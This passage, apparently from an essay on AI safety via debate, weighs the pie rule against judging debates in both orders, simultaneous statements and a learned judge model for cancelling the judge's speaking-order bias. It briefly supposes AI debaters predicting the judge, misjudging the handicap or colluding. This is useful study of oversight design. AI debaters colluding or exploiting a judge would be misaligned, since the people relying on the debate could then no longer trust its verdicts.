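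| Pie rule | 1 | 1 | Bias cancels if the debaters name the right handicap | Debaters who can predict the judge | Debaters misjudge the handicap or collude |

The last two rows count a single judgement, on the assumption that the judge can give a graded score in one reading. If the organiser has to average eight verdicts to get a score, the judge is already judging each question eight times. Four of those verdicts could come from a second debate in the opposite order. The only extra work would be running that debate, which usually takes little compute with AI debaters.

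The pie rule could still help where the order effect varies from question to question, the debaters can predict it, and the judge is too expensive to use twice. For example, the judge might be a panel of specialists who need a day to read one debate about a drug trial. Suppose again that speaking second is worth nothing on half the questions and 0.8 on the rest. A fixed handicap set at the average of 0.4 is off by 0.4 every time. Debaters who can tell the two kinds of question apart would name a handicap close to 0 or 0.8, and even if they were off by 0.2, the error would be halved. The organiser would also need a good reason not to use simultaneous statements, such as a debate that depends on quick, direct replies. Simultaneous statements cost no more if the panel reads a single version, and the only order effects left would come from anchoring and page position.

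These conditions are hard to meet together. Debaters normally learn to predict a judge from a large number of verdicts, and an expensive judge gives few. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. The debaters could learn from that model too, but the organiser could also use it to judge the debate in both orders and work out a handicap for that question without any bargaining. The pie rule would improve on this only if the debaters knew something about the panel that the model didn't capture.
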